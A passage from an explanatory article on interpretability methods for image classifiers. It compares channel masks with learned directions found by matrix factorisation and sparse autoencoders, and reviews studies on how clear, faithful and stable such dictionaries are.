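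A channel mask can't separate these features. Keeping only channel 1 leaves (5, 0), which is the whole ear plus part of the fur. Keeping only channel 2 leaves (0, 4), which is what a wheel of strength 4 would produce, so the later layers may respond to a wheel that isn't in the photograph. No mask of zeros and ones leaves only the fur, (3, 4). Multipliers of 0.6 and 1 would isolate the fur here, but not in a photograph with a different mixture of ear and fur.

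The remedy is to attribute the score to the directions instead of the channels. If direction *d*ⱼ is present at strength *z*ⱼ, its gradient times activation is

*z*ⱼ · (*d*ⱼ · ∂*F*/∂*a*).

Suppose the "labrador retriever" score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation in either channel. Channel attribution assigns 2.5 to channel 1 and 2 to channel 2. Attribution to directions assigns 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the ear, 5 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 3.5 to the fur and nothing to the wheel. Both lists add up to 4.5, but only the second shows that fur contributed most.

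This requires knowing the directions and their strengths. The activations (5, 4) could also come from an ear of strength 5 and a wheel of strength 4, so any method for finding directions needs an extra assumption. Dictionary learning methods all approximate a table of activations *A* as a product *ZD*, where *D* lists the directions and *Z* their strengths. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), these methods differ only in their constraints. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compares four of them.

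| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | One direction for each list of activations | Can't describe an ear and fur together |
| Principal component analysis | Directions at right angles | Can't represent overlapping directions, and may reconstruct impossible negative activations |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative numbers in *Z* or *D* | Builds activations by adding parts |
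| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes *Z*, and few of its values are nonzero | Can have more directions than channels |

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

For one photograph, the block of activations in inception4d becomes a matrix *A* with 196 rows for the positions and 528 columns for the channels. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for the *Z* and *D* that minimise

‖*A* − *ZD*‖², with no negative entries in *Z* or *D*.

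With six groups, *Z* has 196 rows and 6 columns, and *D* has 6 rows and 528 columns. Each row of *D* is a mixture of channels, and the matching column of *Z* shows where that mixture occurs. This reduces 103,488 activations to 4,344 numbers but loses some detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that such groups seemed more independent and meaningful than groups found when negative numbers were allowed. The groups describe only one photograph, so another photograph needs its own.

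The same calculation can group attributions instead of activations, and the groups will differ. In the earlier example, ear, fur and grass had activations of 2, 2 and 3, but integrated gradients gave them shares of 1, 1 and 0. The factorisation minimises squared error, so large values affect the groups most. Factorising the activations will probably produce a group for grass, but factorising the shares gives no basis for one because grass has a share of 0. Using shares may also separate two channels that are always active together if one supports the class and the other counts against it. Shares can be negative, so a researcher has to split them into positive and negative parts before factorising them.

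Factorising activations summarises what the network detected, while factorising attributions summarises what contributed to the decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds a third option, factorising the gradients, which summarises what would change the output.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) makes the directions reusable by learning them from many photographs that the network assigns to the same class. It cuts the photographs into crops and averages each channel over all positions in a crop, so each crop becomes one row of *A*. For a new photograph, it keeps *D* fixed and searches only for the strengths. When a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", the two most influential directions corresponded to dirt and to ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow.

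The CRAFT paper also tested whether its explanations helped people predict a classifier's answers on new images. For a husky-or-wolf classifier with a known bias, people given CRAFT explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people given none. The best pixel method, Grad-CAM, reached 1.34. For photographs of leaves, CRAFT scored only slightly higher than the best pixel method, 1.15 to 1.13. For two similar species of fox, people did worse with CRAFT than without any explanation (0.87), and no pixel method helped either.

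### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary by training a small network to compress and rebuild activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. The encoder turns the activations *a* into coefficients *z*, one for each direction:

*z* = max(0, *W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ).

The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions:

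*â* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b*.

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* · Σⱼ *z*ⱼ,

averaged over many lists of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero.

In the two-channel example, the penalty supplies the missing assumption. Ear at strength 2 and fur at strength 5 reproduce the channel values (5, 4) exactly, as do ear at strength 5 and wheel at strength 4. The penalty is 7*λ* for the first description and 9*λ* for the second, so training favours the first. But if the photograph showed a floppy-eared dog beside a wheel, with ear at strength 5 and wheel at strength 4, the penalty would favour the wrong description. The method depends on such combinations being rare.

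Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on activations from five early layers of GoogLeNet, sampled at ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many directions as the layers had channels. Researchers had already identified a family of channels that detect curves at different angles, but some angles were missing. Tests with artificial curves showed that some of the learned directions detected curves at the missing angles. A mask over channels couldn't have isolated these detectors, because no channel corresponded to them.

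The autoencoder also split a channel for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. It split the channel for two orientations of curve less cleanly, producing a detector for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third detector weakened and the other two grew stronger. This suggests that the third detector was partly an artefact of the penalty chosen, though Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test.

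Some features were also spread more widely than Gorton expected. GoogLeNet's layers have parallel branches with different filter sizes, and the main experiments on the two deepest layers covered only one branch of each. A later experiment on all branches of inception3b measured what share of each feature's positive weight lay in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. The share ranged from almost none to about 80%, and Gorton thinks many features are probably spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across layers, which a dictionary for a single layer can't fully capture.

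### Masking the dictionary

A mask over dictionary coefficients has one multiplier *m*ⱼ per direction. The program decomposes the activations, multiplies the coefficients by the mask, rebuilds the layer and runs the rest of the network:

*a*′ = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b* + *e*, where *e* = *a* − *â*.

The last term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't describe. A researcher can add it back or leave it out, and both choices have drawbacks.

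Suppose the autoencoder slightly underestimates the fur in the labrador photograph and returns strengths of 2 for ear and 4.5 for fur. It rebuilds the activations as (4.7, 3.6), so the error is (0.3, 0.4), which in this case is fur at strength 0.5.

| Mask | Error left out | Error added back |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ear and fur | (4.7, 3.6) | (5, 4) |
| Keep ear, remove fur | (2, 0) | (2.3, 0.4) |

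Leaving out the reconstruction error changes the input to the later layers even when the mask keeps everything, so any change in the score combines the effects of the mask and the imperfect reconstruction. Adding the error back restores the original activations exactly if every multiplier is 1, but the version meant to have no fur still contains some information about fur. That information could keep the score high, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that fur is irrelevant.

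CRAFT leaves the error out. It scales each direction by a random multiplier between 0 and 1 and measures a direction's importance by the variance in the score that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers were fixed. This credits features that can replace each other. In the earlier example with the score capped at 2, the multipliers bring the combined contribution of ear and fur below the cap in half the draws, so both get credit and grass gets none. In tests on more than 100,000 images, this ranking was better than an older gradient-based one at identifying directions that affected the score.

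The part that the reconstruction leaves out can be large. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* compares several methods and reports a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 for non-negative matrix factorisation in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. It is therefore worth reporting the score with an all-ones mask and testing the error term on its own, as if it were another feature.

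### Are directions clearer to people?

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared single channels, which they call neurons, with learned directions. They recruited 481 people and collected 16,835 responses. The task was similar to Borowski and colleagues' recognition test and used photographs as the strong and weak examples.

The researchers took 80 neurons from each of two networks and matched each neuron with one learned direction. For each neuron, they found the 300 photographs that activated it most, used CRAFT to learn ten directions from the activations of the neuron's layer, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest in those photographs. Each participant saw either neurons or directions.

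| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, examples matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, examples matched by subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments address the weakness described earlier, that people can sort the photographs by subject without noticing what the unit detects. These experiments used weak examples from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones, or from related categories. The advantage of learned directions on ResNet-50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so simple sorting by subject can't explain it. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly succeeded in matching the categories.

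In both networks, people recognised directions from deeper layers more easily, while the trend for neurons was weaker and not statistically significant. People did about equally well on ResNet-50 and VGG16 with neurons, but better on ResNet-50 with learned directions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's finding that newer networks are no easier to understand may therefore hold only for single units.

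A clearer direction isn't necessarily a more important one. Colin and colleagues measured how much each neuron or direction mattered to the class score, using gradient times activation on the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly. They found no significant difference between neurons and directions in ResNet-50 (average difference 0.0002, *p* = 0.36) and slightly higher importance for directions in VGG16 (0.002, *p* = 0.001). The directions were no less important than the neurons, but the study gives little reason to think that they matter more to the networks' decisions.

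The comparison may also favour the directions somewhat, because CRAFT fitted each dictionary to photographs that already had something in common, and the researchers then chose the most prevalent of ten directions. They leave dictionaries learned from a layer's full activations to future work. They used matrix factorisation instead of sparse autoencoders because it is more stable and can't produce directions with negative activations, so their percentages don't measure how readable autoencoder features are.

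### Vision transformers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of vision transformers, one after each layer. The residual stream is the running total that each processing step reads from and adds to. Their autoencoders keep only the *k* largest coefficients, which enforces sparsity without a penalty.

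The researchers labelled 6,600 features across three transformers. In a blind test, they and 16 non-experts rated features as clearer than single neurons in every layer. Features in early layers tended to represent colours and lines, while those in later layers tended to represent objects and their parts. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, such as one that represented the narrow space between two objects.

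The residual replacement model links features across layers in a graph whose nodes are the features, plus a node for each layer's reconstruction error. The importance of a link is the gradient times the difference between the earlier feature's activation and its median over many images. Starting from the class score, the program selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features one layer earlier that most affect those, and so on. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the resulting circuit ran from features for green colour, through features for round shapes and round fruit, to a feature specific to that kind of apple.

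To test a circuit, Kim and colleagues measured how much of the class score it preserves:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with no circuit) / (full score − score with no circuit).

The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
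| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features have a large advantage, which shows that dictionaries can work well beyond convolutional networks. Part of this advantage may come from each feature combining many neurons, so that one feature preserves more of a layer's activity than one neuron does. A circuit can also include an error node, as one of the published examples does, and this node preserves information nobody has interpreted. Correcting noisy gradients also mattered, since faithfulness for features on ViT was 74.2% without the corrections.

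An editing experiment provides more direct evidence. Photographs of freight cars in ImageNet often contain graffiti, and in one circuit, graffiti contributed to the class "freight car". The researchers looked for similar misleading features in seven classes, using a single photograph for each, and removed the feature they found. The network's score for distinguishing photographs of the real object from photographs with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analysed each class's entire training set reached 0.917 on the same test.

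Kim and colleagues simplify by averaging each feature over all the patches, so a circuit can't distinguish fur on the ear from fur on the flank. It also leaves out how the attention steps move information between patches.

### How far can a dictionary be trusted?

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different dictionaries. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) changed only the random starting point and matched each direction with its closest counterpart in the other run. For an autoencoder trained on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. They interpret this as roughly half the concepts surviving. In one comparison, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in the other run, so an explanation that relies on such a concept depends partly on the random starting point.

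Their remedy is to require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. This made the dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods, with similar reconstruction error. Stable dictionaries can still be wrong, though, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the true directions in artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Some features occurred much more often than others, as in real networks. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most frequent features. A dictionary that reconstructs activations well may therefore lack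 a rare feature, such as a watermark that appears in few photographs.

They also trained autoencoders on language models with some of the autoencoders' weights held at or near random values. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has learned the network's own features.

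The second result is less damaging than it sounds. One of the restricted versions only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to the starting point, far more than chance would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. The experiments also didn't include vision models. But Colin and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, compared their directions mainly with neurons, which is a weaker test than comparing them with a partly random dictionary.

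More elaborate methods don't always find more interpretable directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than single neurons on an automated measure of interpretability, but directions from K-means, the simpler method, scored higher still.

Learned directions, like channels, also come without labels. Gorton interpreted directions using generated pictures and photographs from ten levels of activation, and Kim and colleagues labelled theirs by hand. A dictionary for inception4d with eight times as many directions as channels would have 4,224 entries. Only a few would be active at any one position, but someone would still have to work out what each of those few detects and test the label on new images. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*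 (2025) therefore treats the features as hypotheses to test with experiments.
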